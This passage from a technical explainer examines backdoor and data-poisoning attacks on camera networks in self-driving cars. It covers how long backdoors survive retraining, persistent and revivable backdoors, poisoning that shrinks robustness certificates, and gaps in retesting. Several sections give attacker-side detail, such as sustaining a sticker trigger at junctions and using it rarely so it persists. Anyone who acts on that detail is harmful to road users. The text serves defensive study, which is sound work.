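Sorting by location also doesn't stop someone who puts the same sticker up at 15 junctions. Counting all clips of that sticker as one example would stop them, but the developer would first have to recognise the sticker as unusual, which is the original problem. Grouping clips that share either a junction or a car wouldn't work either, because cars drive through many junctions and these links would soon join most of the dataset into one group.

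The proof also assumes that each network chooses one answer from a list, such as the type of a sign. Lane boundaries and bounding boxes would need another way to combine the networks' outputs, and a new proof.

A developer could avoid the delay in the car by running the vote only in the data centre and comparing its outputs with those of the single network intended for release. The guarantee would not apply to that network, but disagreements could still expose a backdoor, though only if the test images included the trigger on the right kind of object. The vote and the network would both correctly classify a speed-limit sign with the yellow sticker, so the developer would need a picture of a stop sign with the sticker to see the difference.

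## Does a backdoor survive the next round of retraining?

A backdoor planted in one batch of data usually fades if the developer keeps training the same network on new, clean data. It survives if the developer trains every version from scratch on an archive that still holds the poisoned recordings. It should disappear if the developer reuses neither the old weights nor the old recordings. Most of the evidence comes from very small, mislabeled images, so it applies only loosely to road driving. If an object the attacker planted stays in place, the fleet may record it again for every update.

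### Three ways to update a network

Write $D_t$ for the data collected for update $t$, $F_t$ for the resulting network, and $g$ for a training procedure that takes some data and some starting weights. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that training starts from random weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Can Backdoor Attacks Survive Time-Varying Models?*, a paper later retitled *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, distinguish these methods:

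| Update method | Definition | What happens to poison that arrived once |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data | $F_t = g(D_t, F_{t-1})$ | It leaves the data, but the starting weights still carry its influence |
| Retraining on the whole archive | $F_t = g(D_0 \cup \dots \cup D_t, \varnothing)$ | It stays in the data, and every version learns it afresh |
| Retraining on replaced data | $F_t = g(D_t, \varnothing)$ | It leaves both the data and the weights |

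Fine-tuning takes the fewest resources. Retraining on the archive takes more computing as the archive grows, and each new batch has less influence. Replacing the data requires a new collection large and varied enough to train the network from scratch, which is hard when the rare scenes took years to gather.

Car makers rarely say which retraining method they use. The design in Karpathy's patent adds new recordings to the existing training set, so any poisoned recordings already in the set would stay there, whatever weights the training starts from.

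### How quickly fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Li and colleagues measure a backdoor's survivability as the number of later updates for which its attack success rate stays above a chosen threshold. For example, a backdoor whose rate starts at 96% and falls to 80%, 61% and 44% over three updates has a survivability of two at a 50% threshold.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Half of the training pictures were used to train the initial network. The other half supplied the updates, with the pictures rotated two degrees further in each update to imitate a camera that slowly tilts. Without updates, accuracy fell from 92% to 47% after 14 rotations, so the updates were necessary. The trigger was a small yellow square on mislabelled pictures, which were added to either the initial training data or the first update. The table gives the average number of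 clean updates that the backdoor survived on CIFAR-10, over five runs of up to 14 updates each.

| When the poison arrived | Poisoned share | Above 75% success | Above 50% | Above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 1% | 2.8 | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| Initial training | 5% | 0.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Initial training | 20% | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| First update | 1% | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| First update | 5% | 0.2 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
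| First update | 20% | 0.2 | 3.4 | 7.4 |

The bottom half of the table is closer to a fleet data loop, where poisoned data arrives after the first network is deployed. These backdoors started with a success rate of at least 95%, which usually dropped below 75% after a single clean update. Using twenty times as much poisoned data kept the success rate above 25% for only about three more updates.

When the initial training data was poisoned, a larger share of poison made the backdoor fade sooner. Li and colleagues don't explain this, and the runs varied so much that I wouldn't build a theory on it.

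Trigger size mattered more. When the trigger was a square covering a quarter of the picture, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for about 12 updates, even when the poison arrived in the first update. Few roadside objects fill a quarter of a camera image, but if the software first crops the image to a sign, a sticker could cover a quarter of the cropped image.

The developer's choice of learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, also made a large difference. At a rate of 0.005, a backdoor from the first update stayed above 25% for 7.2 updates. This fell to 5.4 updates at the default rate of 0.01, one update at 0.05, and 0.2 updates at 0.5. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it to zero removed most backdoors within one update. A car maker worried about its network losing rare skills might prefer a low learning rate, which would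 also preserve a backdoor for longer.

### Why clean data can erase a trigger it never shows

A clean update can weaken a backdoor even if none of its pictures contains the trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), which concerns language models, uses an approximation that applies to other networks as well. Let $B(\theta)$ be the penalty for failing to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, so that a low $B$ means a strong backdoor. If $G$ is the gradient of the penalty on clean data and $\eta$ the learning rate, one training step changes $B$ to roughly

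$$B(\theta - \eta G) \approx B(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla B(\theta)\cdot G$$

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so $B$ rises and the backdoor weakens. When they point the same way, clean training strengthens the backdoor, and when they are at right angles, the step barely changes it.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, backdoors faded faster when the data changed more between updates. A backdoor stayed above 25% for 9.4 updates when the data wasn't rotated between updates, and for 3.4 updates when it was rotated six degrees each time. A fleet moving into a new country might therefore lose a backdoor faster than one collecting more data from the same motorway.

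Fading can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-reconstruction method described earlier, flagged three kinds of backdoor in freshly poisoned networks but missed all three after clean fine-tuning. It had been set to find triggers that work 99% of the time, and lowering that threshold to 50% made it flag clean networks as well. A developer would therefore do better to search for backdoors before the next update than after it.

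### When old data stays in the mix

When Li and colleagues retrained a network from scratch on all the data, the backdoor still had a 100% success rate because the poisoned pictures were still in the training set. They defined a second method, retraining on replaced data, but didn't test it. They then concentrated on a third, fine-tuning, so their reassuring results apply only to that method.

Many developers would choose something in between and, like *DriveFoundry*, train on new recordings together with a sample of old ones. The sample might include the poisoned clips, but even clean old data may help a backdoor survive. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoored language model that was trained to judge the sentiment of sentences, then trained further on mathematics and programming. The backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and the model's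 accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. Adding clean sentiment data to the later training restored accuracy to about 88% and the backdoor's success rate to 100%. Perhaps preserving the original skill also preserved the backdoor attached to it. The paper studies text models and attacks built to persist, so its results are a reason for caution about old data, but its percentages are not estimates for camera networks.

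### One month of exposure

Suppose an attacker leaves an object at three junctions for 30 days and then removes it. With the traffic and upload rate assumed earlier, the fleet sends in 180 clips. Assume that all of them reach the training set, and that the developer adds 50,000 clips a month to an archive of one million and releases a new version every month.

| Version | Fine-tuning on the month's clips | Retraining on the whole archive | Retraining on the month's clips alone |
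|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 180 of 50,000 (0.36%) | 180 of 1,050,000 (0.017%) | 180 of 50,000 (0.36%) |
| Month 2 | None, but the weights come from month 1 | 180 of 1,100,000 (0.016%) | None |
| Month 7 | None, after six clean updates | 180 of 1,350,000 (0.013%) | None |

Correctly labelled clips often fail to create a backdoor, so assuming that the planted clips created one in month 1 favours the attacker. Under that assumption, if the averages for 5% poisoning also applied here, fine-tuning would leave the backdoor's success rate above 50% in month 3 and below 25% by month 7.

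Retraining on the archive starts with a much smaller poisoned share, so the backdoor is less likely to form. But if 180 clips are enough in month 1, they will probably be enough in month 7. Halving the share would take another 21 months of collection, and the number of poisoned clips would not fall. The only direct remedy is to delete them (see the discussion of provenance).

If a developer retrains each month on only that month's clips, the poison is gone in month 2, provided that no pretrained component or automatic labeller learned from it. A developer is more likely to keep a moving window of data. With a six-month window, the 180 clips would stay in the training data for six versions and then all drop out at once.

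### Backdoors built to last

Fine-tuning is a much weaker remedy when the attacker has prepared for it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) studied networks that learn one task after another using methods designed to prevent forgetting. They planted three existing kinds of backdoor during the first of five tasks. For a picture of a dog, maps of which parts of the image influenced the network's answer showed the influence shifting from the trigger to the dog's face. One attack stopped working on that picture at the second task, another at the third and the last at the fourth.

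Their own attacks need more access. One alters the code that calculates the training penalty, and the other requires control over the training of a single task. In the single-task attack, the attacker writes the backdoor into the neurons most important to that task. These neurons tend to stay stable because later tasks rely largely on others and many training methods deliberately protect them. In one measurement, stable neurons changed by 0.05 on average over the later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen ones. The single-task attack achieved average success rates of 82% to 95% across two network designs, three datasets and six training methods.

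Guo and colleagues also photographed 200 scenes containing an orange ball as a physical trigger. The attack worked on 86% of them with one training method and 82% with another. The datasets were versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in most of them each task introduced new classes. A perception network mostly keeps recognising the same classes in new places, so its weights may change differently.

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) tests backdoors on German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. On both datasets, fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate of an ordinary patch backdoor to nearly zero. The paper's own attack trains the network in two stages. It first plants the backdoor, then simulates clean fine-tuning while keeping the weights close to their values from the first stage. This backdoor kept a high success rate through later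 fine-tuning.

An attacker who can only use stickers can't do any of this. It matters to a car maker that builds on a network downloaded from elsewhere, because routine updates can't be relied on to remove a backdoor.

### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied several removal methods to backdoored networks, then briefly trained the treated networks on one to five poisoned pictures. The table gives average attack success rates over ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and nine on German traffic signs.

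| Removal method | CIFAR-10, after removal | CIFAR-10, after brief retraining | Signs, after removal | Signs, after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune suspicious neurons (ANP) | 17% | 51% | 11% | 64% |
| Reconstruct the trigger and unlearn it (BTI-DBF) | 25% | 68% | 14% | 36% |
| Train on deliberately difficult pictures (SAU) | 11% | 78% | 9% | 46% |
| Train on the real trigger with correct labels | 0.4% | 10% | 0% | 0.4% |

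Networks that had never contained a backdoor resisted the same brief retraining, so the few poisoned pictures were mostly reviving what remained of the original backdoor in the weights. Results varied widely around the averages. On traffic signs treated with SAU, one backdoor had a 0% success rate after retraining and another had 92%.

The one to five poisoned pictures that Zhu and colleagues used are less alarming than they sound, because they could make up a third of the brief retraining. They were mixed with clean pictures equal to 0.02% of the training set, which is about ten for CIFAR-10. By comparison, five poisoned clips in a monthly update of 50,000 would be 0.01%. The networks had also been through deliberate backdoor removal, and a backdoor that had instead faded over several routine updates might be harder to revive.

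The bottom row is the most useful for a developer who has found the planted object. Training on photos of stop signs bearing the sticker, labelled "stop", removed the backdoor far more thoroughly than methods that have to guess the trigger. Zhu and colleagues' method, which doesn't need to know the trigger, came close on CIFAR-10, where the attack's success rate was 12% after retraining, but it reduced ordinary accuracy from 90% to 84%.

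Of the data used in these persistence experiments, the sign images most closely resemble driving data. Each is 32 pixels wide and shows one sign, with no street, other road users or sequence of frames.

### A fleet that keeps passing the same object

An attacker who leaves the object in place can keep poisoning later updates, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive on its own. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor with 5% poisoning, then added a much smaller amount to every later update. At 0.05%, or about a dozen pictures per update if each used all 25,000 available, the backdoor stayed above 75% success for an average of 12 updates and above 50% for all 14. The learning-rate schedule that had removed one-off backdoors reduced the average time above 75% only to 10.8 updates.

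Li and colleagues treat this as a more powerful attacker, such as a major supplier of training data. On a road, a sticker that nobody removes may be enough. In the monthly example, the three junctions would supply 0.36% of every update. A limit of ten clips per location would reduce that to 0.06%, which is still above the level that sustained the backdoor in the experiment. The limit would work better if it applied across all months, so that a junction contributed nothing after its first ten clips.

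The yellow squares came with false labels, so the comparison favours the attacker in one important respect. Correctly labelled clips of a stickered speed-limit sign may not be enough to maintain a fading backdoor. An automatic labeller that made the same mistake every month would be a much better source of new poisoned data.

Using the backdoor also puts it at risk. When a car misreads a stickered stop sign, it may record the event. If an annotator then labels the clip "stop", the developer has a training example that contradicts the backdoor. An attacker who wants the backdoor to last therefore has a reason to use it rarely, or only where cars are unlikely to upload the result.

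## What is robustness evidence for an earlier version worth after retraining on fleet data?

Robustness evidence for an earlier version is worth fairly little once the developer retrains the network. The developer can reuse the requirements, the test methods and any independently collected test scenes, but the measurements and certificates apply to weights the cars no longer run. Even updates on clean data make a network fail on some inputs it used to handle. Repeating the tests catches many of those failures, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the tests. Test scenes from the same fleet as the training data may also be poisoned.

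### The argument from version 7 to version 8

In an earlier example, version 7 of a network correctly classified 98% of stop signs in fog, in low sun and under graffiti. Suppose the developer has now trained version 8 on new fleet data. It would be convenient to argue as follows:

1. Version 7 passed its robustness tests.
2. Version 8 came from the same process.
3. That process produces robust networks.
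4. Therefore version 8 is robust.

People tend to leave the third premise unstated. One passing version supports it only weakly. If versions 1 to 7 all passed, the support is stronger, because a process that has worked seven times will probably work again under similar conditions.

The second premise fails when the data is untrusted. Version 8 may have the same training code, network design and labelling rules as version 7, but its data is different, since new data was the reason for retraining. In the notation used earlier, version 7 is $g(D_7, F_6)$ and version 8 is $g(D_8, F_7)$ if the developer fine-tunes, with the same procedure $g$. Test results for version 7 support a claim about version 8 only if the differences between $D_7$ and $D_8$ don't affect robustness.

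It is reasonable to assume that a version retrained on clean data is as robust as the earlier one, though this is often slightly wrong. But if the new data came from customer fleets, an outsider may have chosen part of the difference between the two versions. Seven good versions in a row don't protect against this, because the attacker decides when to start.

### Ordinary updates also break things

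An input that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip. If $\hat y_i^{\text{old}}$ and $\hat y_i^{\text{new}}$ are the two versions' answers for test picture $i$, and $y_i$ is the right answer, the negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat y_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\big]$$

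Negative flips appear even when the training process and data stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same million-picture dataset from different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. With a smaller network, training a second copy left the error rate at about 30%, but 6.44% of the pictures went from right to wrong.

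A good traffic-sign network has fewer errors to move around, so its rate would be lower. The 6.44% was about 30% of what would have occurred if the two networks' errors had been unrelated. If the same ratio held for two versions that are each 98% accurate, the rate would be

$$0.30 \times 0.98 \times 0.02 \approx 0.6\%$$

or about 60 newly misread signs in a test of 10,000. Those 60 would appear without new data or an attacker, so a developer couldn't detect poisoning just by noticing that some signs had got worse.

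Yan and colleagues reduced the rate to 2.35% by adding a penalty for differences between the new network's outputs and the old one's, with a larger penalty on pictures that the old network had classified correctly. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the rate further, to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many weights.

A fleet data loop also selects its new data, and this selection can make negative flips more common. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024), Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib repeatedly chose images the network was uncertain about for labelling, retrained, and compared each network with the previous one. Accuracy kept rising. The negative flip rate fell on CIFAR-10 but rose on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten.

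They also tried a set of 15 classes. The rate fell when each class had the same number of training pictures, but rose when some classes had only a fifth as many and were still common in the test. Road data is very uneven in this way, with many parked cars and hardly any overturned lorries. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when an update adds classes, as it might when a fleet enters a country with unfamiliar signs.

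### When average robustness rises and safe inputs fail

Robustness can flip in the same way. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call an input a robustness negative flip if no small change to it fooled the old network but some small change fools the new one. They search for the most harmful change separately for each network, so a change that the old network would have resisted may fool the new one.

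One study tested seven published CIFAR-10 networks on 2,000 pictures. All seven had been trained to resist small changes to a picture's colours, and the test allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255. Whenever a network was replaced with one that was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the pictures lost the robustness that they had with the old network.

In the worst of these replacements, the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. Converted into numbers of pictures, the results were:

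| | Old network resisted | Old network failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network resisted | 1,043 | 144 | 1,187 |
| New network failed | 126 | 687 | 813 |
| Total | 1,169 | 831 | 2,000 |

Overall, the new network handled 18 more pictures safely than the old one. But it failed to handle safely 126 (nearly 11%) of the 1,169 pictures that the old network had handled safely. If the pictures had been road scenes and most of the 126 had shown stop signs in low sun, the new network would have been worse than the old one at some junctions every evening, despite being better on average.

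These percentages aren't estimates for a monthly fleet update. The seven networks came from different research groups and had different designs, so they differ more than one network does before and after retraining on more data. The tests also used tiny computed changes to the input, and a robust result means only that a strong attack found none that worked.

The remedy that Angioni and colleagues propose is called robustness-congruent adversarial training, or RCAT. It starts with the new, more robust network $f_{\text{new}}$ and trains it further on pictures $x'$ that an attack algorithm has altered. For each one, the adjusted network $f$ incurs the penalty

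$$(1-\alpha-\beta)\,L\big(f(x'),y\big) + \alpha\, d\big(f(x'),f_{\text{new}}(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x')=y\big]\, d\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two networks' outputs. The $\alpha$ term preserves what the new network does well. The $\beta$ term applies only to altered pictures that the old network got right, and pulls the outputs towards the old network's. The table compares three ways of making the same replacement as above.

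| Update method | Ordinary error | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replacement | 12.89% | 3.34% | 40.65% | 6.30% |
| Method of Yan and colleagues | 6.77% | 1.20% | 66.10% | 26.10% |
| RCAT | 11.25% | 2.30% | 40.45% | 6.00% |

Yan and colleagues' method reduced ordinary flips, as intended, but it ruined robustness because it trained on unaltered pictures. A developer who looked only at the first two columns would have chosen the least robust network of the three.

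RCAT avoided that damage, but over ten replacements it reduced robustness flips by an average of only 0.18 percentage points. In three of the ten, it produced more flips than simple replacement. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that RCAT only mitigates the problem.

RCAT also relies on the old network being sound. Pulling version 8 towards version 7's behaviour might weaken a newly planted backdoor if version 7 is clean, but it might preserve an existing backdoor if version 7 already has one. Nobody seems to have tested either case.

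### How poisoned data can shrink a certificate

Some robustness evidence comes as a mathematical guarantee. In randomized smoothing, software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and lets the network classify them all. The most common answer becomes the final one. Suppose the network gives that answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, and the noise has strength $\sigma$. Then no change to the picture smaller than

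$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the final answer. This distance is the certified radius. The formula resembles the one for cleaning training pictures with a diffusion model, but here the noise goes into the picture that the network is classifying, so the guarantee covers changes made after training.

With only two possible answers, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a top-answer probability of 0.99 gives

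$$0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$$

and a probability of 0.95 gives

$$0.25 \times 1.64 \approx 0.41$$

The network's prediction is the same in both cases, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the certified radius is 29% smaller. An update can therefore weaken a robustness guarantee without causing any new errors on the ordinary test.

Both radii are small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a distance of 0.58 spread evenly over them changes each by less than 3 steps out of 255. A visible sticker would change the picture by far more than 0.58.

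Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, tried to reduce the certified radius by altering all the training pictures of one class, about a tenth of the training set, while leaving the labels correct. On CIFAR-10, they chose ships and changed each colour value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They computed the changes by repeatedly simulating the victim's training and adjusting the pictures to make the resulting radius as small as possible.

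The victim then trained a new network from scratch with one of three methods designed to produce large certified radii. Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy pictures, MACER directly rewards a larger radius, and SmoothAdv trains on noisy pictures that an attack has altered. The table gives the results for ships at $\sigma = 0.25$, with the radius of any misclassified picture counted as zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Accuracy on ships, clean data | Accuracy on ships, poisoned data |
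|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Mehra and colleagues summarise the reduction in average radius as more than 30%. That holds for every CIFAR-10 setting they tested, where the reduction ranged from 31% to 89%. On handwritten digits, where they allowed changes of up to 0.1, the reduction was only about 25% in four of the nine settings.

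Accuracy on the poisoned class also fell, so this attack is less stealthy than the two-answer calculation suggests. A developer would notice a class dropping from 86% to 27%. The 11-point drop on ships with MACER would be easier to miss. If accuracy on the other nine classes didn't change, overall accuracy would fall by only about one point, so the developer would need to check each class separately.

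Robust training protected the network only when the attacker hadn't planned for it. When Mehra and colleagues designed the poison for ordinary training, it cut accuracy on ships from 93% to 0.4% in an ordinarily trained network, but only from 89% to 88% in one trained with Gaussian augmentation.

The poisoned data made the retrained networks easier to fool, and their smaller certified radii were correct. With Gaussian augmentation, the average change needed to fool the smoothed network fell from 1.75 to 0.13. A developer who recalculated the certificates for version 8 would see the smaller radius, but one who quoted version 7's average radius of 0.521 for version 8 would be mistaken.

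This attack needs far more access than a scene-only attacker has. Mehra and colleagues changed the images digitally, and in the main experiment they changed a whole class. In a smaller test, they altered 500 bird pictures, 1% of the dataset, by up to 0.06 and cut the average radius for five target pictures from 0.63 to 0.26. They chose those 500 because they were the closest to each target.

For comparison, they also laid a faint copy of another picture over each ship. With Gaussian augmentation, this reduced the average radius only from 0.521 to 0.470. An overlay is a poor substitute for a real object, but the small effect suggests that the precise computation caused most of the damage.

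### What a test without the trigger can measure

Suppose version 8 misreads 2% of ordinary stop signs and 75% of those with a particular yellow sticker. If $e$ is the first rate, $a$ the second and $\tau$ the share of test signs with the sticker, the test measures an error rate of

$$(1-\tau)\,e + \tau a$$

If one stop sign in 50,000 has such a sticker, the backdoor adds about 0.0015 percentage points to the result. A test of 10,000 signs has an 82% chance of containing no stickered signs. A test of 100,000 would contain two on average, and the developer would probably treat any errors on them as ordinary mistakes.

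The measured 2% is correct for ordinary traffic. But the attacker controls $\tau$ on the road, and $\tau = 1$ for a car approaching a stop sign that the attacker has just altered.

Robustness certificates have the same gap. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) built backdoors that attack the certificate rather than the network's answer. The networks kept normal accuracy and certified robustness on clean images, but certified robustness fell by up to 95 percentage points when the trigger was present. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough. Certificates calculated for clean test images before release would still be valid for those images, but the percentage of images certified would no longer describe what cars encountered once someone used the trigger.

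Calculating a certificate for every image while the car is driving would reveal that the guarantee is missing. The car would then need a fallback, such as slowing down or asking the driver to take over, and the attacker could trigger it at will. The certification method would also have to be fast. Mehra and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which is too many to process in a moving car.

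A valid certificate for the current camera image guarantees only that small changes to that image won't alter the network's answer, so it doesn't rule out a physical backdoor. If the image already contains the sticker, the network may give the wrong answer consistently enough to receive a large certified radius for it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) similarly concludes that certification works against backdoors that behave like small changes to an image, but not against physical ones.

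### When the test scenes come from the same fleet

In Karpathy's design, the validation scenes can come from the same uploads as the training scenes. If the labels also come from the same source, a labelling mistake could affect both the network and its test.

Suppose an automatic labeller draws the lane wrongly whenever two cones stand beside it in an unusual arrangement. Of 200 mislabelled clips, the developer uses 180 for training and 20 for validation. Version 7 still detects the lane correctly, so its output matches none of the 20 validation labels and is counted as wrong on every clip. Version 8 has learned the mistake, and its output matches 15 of the 20 labels.

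| | Matches the validation label | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Version 8 | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The comparison would show 15 improvements and no negative flips. The poisoned test would then hide the backdoor and give the developer a reason to release the backdoored network.

Correctly labelled clips of speed-limit signs with the yellow sticker do less harm in a test, but they don't reveal the backdoor, because a backdoored network reads them correctly. A stop sign with the sticker would reveal it, but the attacker has no reason to supply one before the attack.

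Putting all the data from each junction in either the training set or the validation set doesn't correct a labeller that makes the same mistake everywhere, and it fails if the attacker has placed the same object at junctions in both sets.

An old test set has an advantage here, because if the developer stopped adding to it in March, it can't contain an object that somebody first put beside the road in June. It will gradually become less representative of current roads, so the developer also needs newer scenes. It makes sense to report the results on old and new scenes separately. If version 8 did much better than version 7 on new fleet scenes and slightly worse on the old ones, someone should look at the clips that account for the improvement.

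### The reply that every version is retested anyway

A car maker could reasonably object that nobody releases version 8 based on version 7's results. If engineers run the full test suite on every version, they don't need to infer a new version's robustness from the previous version's results.

Retesting solves much of the problem. It reveals any reduction in the certified radius, and it reveals negative flips if engineers compare individual scenes and not just averages. But Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, argue that complete re-evaluation is often impractical because of cost, time or lack of access to the original data. A developer under pressure to release an update might therefore rerun only the tests that seem relevant to it, which for an update about tunnels might not include tests on stop signs.

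But a full retest of version 8 has the same gaps as the original test of version 7. If the tests didn't include the sticker then and nobody has added it since, both versions can pass. Every round of retraining on fleet data gives an attacker another chance to exploit these gaps, although retraining didn't create them.

Paired tests would help more than additional ordinary ones. The developer photographs the same scene with and without an object and checks that the network's answer stays the same. If $x$ is the original scene and $x_o$ the scene with object $o$ added, the requirement is

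$$f(x_o) = f(x)$$

for every object that shouldn't affect the answer. In Bait and Switch, photographing one green light beside a dog, a cat and a fish would probably have exposed the false rule. With 50 objects and 40 signs, a developer would need 2,000 altered photographs, which is a few days' work on a test track.

Choosing the 50 objects is the hard part. Provenance records could suggest candidates, such as an object that has recently appeared at several junctions in the training data, but a paired test can expose only a trigger that is one of the 50 objects or resembles one.

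### Can a proof carry over to new weights?

Engineers who have proved a property of version 7 of a network may not have to start the proof again for version 8. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) worked out when parts of an old proof remain usable after a developer slightly adjusts a driving network.

One common kind of proof goes through the network layer by layer. For each layer $i$ it gives a set $S_i$ that contains every output the layer can produce from the permitted inputs. If the last set contains only safe outputs, the whole network is safe for those inputs. After an update, engineers can keep the old sets and check whether each new layer $g'_{i+1}$ still fits:

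$$g'_{i+1}(x) \in S_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } x \in S_i$$

The first layer must also map the permitted inputs into $S_1$, and the last must produce only safe outputs. If every check succeeds, the old conclusion holds for the new weights. Each check covers only one layer, so they can run in parallel.

Cheng and Yan tried reusing proofs on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that followed lanes using a camera. In the best case, the new proof took 0.16% as long as the original. The method suits fine-tuning with a very low learning rate. If the developer retrains from scratch, the new layers will probably have little in common with the old ones, and the checks for reusing the proof will fail even if the network is safe.

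Other methods reuse less of the earlier verification or interfere more with retraining. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the old proof to speed up a new one, but the updated network still has to pass verification. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) uses the old certificates to guide retraining so that it preserves as much of the verified behaviour as possible.

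Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues go further and calculate, before the update, how far the weights can safely move. Let $\phi$ be a penalty that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They look for a region $T$ around the current weights in which every possible network meets a limit $\delta$ on its average penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

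The developer can then train on any data. If the new weights fall outside the region, software moves them to the nearest point inside it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data, so it holds even if an attacker supplied every recording.

It does depend on the test pictures, which can only estimate the average. To be confident with probability $1-\beta$, the developer has to leave a margin of

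$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With $N = 10{,}000$ pictures and 99.9% confidence, the margin for sampling error is about 1.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the calculated worst-case error rate on those pictures must therefore be at most 3.1%. The pictures must also be a random sample of the scenes that the guarantee covers, and the developer must not have trained on them.

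The method has worked on small problems. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the whole network on the first task but then updated only its last layer. The calculated bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change. This might prevent a developer from updating a perception network to recognize a new country's signs.

It also guarantees only what the developer specified. If $\phi$ measures accuracy on ordinary signs, a network inside the region can classify those signs accurately and still contain a backdoor. If the developer already knows about the yellow sticker and sets a separate limit on the error rate for stop signs that carry it, later data can't push the error rate above that limit. This would be a strong defence against the return of a known trigger, but the developer can't set such a limit for a trigger they don't know about.

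### What the developer can reuse for version 8

The useful distinction is between evidence about the task, which stays the same when the weights change, and evidence about a particular network.

| What the developer has for version 7 | What to do for version 8 |
|---|---|
| Requirements, such as reading 98% of stop signs in fog | Keep them |
| Test methods, including paired photographs and attack algorithms | Keep them, and add newly discovered attacks |
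| Scenes that staff collected and labelled separately from the fleet | Run the new network on them, if they have stayed out of its training data |
| Validation scenes from customers' cars | Check their labels and locations first, and report results on older scenes separately |
| Error rates and lists of scenes that the network handled safely | Measure them again, scene by scene |
| Certified radii and proofs | Recalculate them, or show that the conditions for reuse hold |
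| A search for backdoors that found none | Repeat it |
| Checks on the training data up to version 7 | Keep the records, and check all the new recordings |

Scenes that the developer's own staff collect on public roads can also be poisoned, since staff drive through the same junctions as everyone else. Their advantage is that an outsider can't easily predict where staff will collect them, and the developer can have people label them without help from the model that labelled the training data. A closed test track gives the developer more control over the scenes but less variety.

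The old results still provide the baseline for finding negative flips, so the developer should keep version 7's output for every test scene, not just its final score. They can also show where to test more thoroughly. If version 7 only just met the requirement for signs in low sun, a small change in the weights could put version 8 below it.

Even after the developer has repeated everything on this list, the results still depend on the assumption that nobody has manipulated the training data. If that is true, it is reasonable to expect the network to behave similarly in tests and on the road, provided the test scenes are numerous and varied enough. But someone who tampered with the data may have arranged for the network to behave differently on exactly the scenes that the tests leave out. Certified defences can replace part of this assumption with a limit on the number of poisoned examples,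 but someone then has to justify that limit.

The developer could at least write down the assumption. In the release record for version 8, it might state that 40,000 of the 50,000 new clips came from customers' cars, that no junction contributed more than ten of them, and that people checked every sign label. It would also have to state that the robustness claim assumes nobody placed the same object at enough junctions to plant a backdoor within those limits. An outside reviewer could then ask how many junctions that would take, and the answer would be much more useful than knowing whether version 7 passed.
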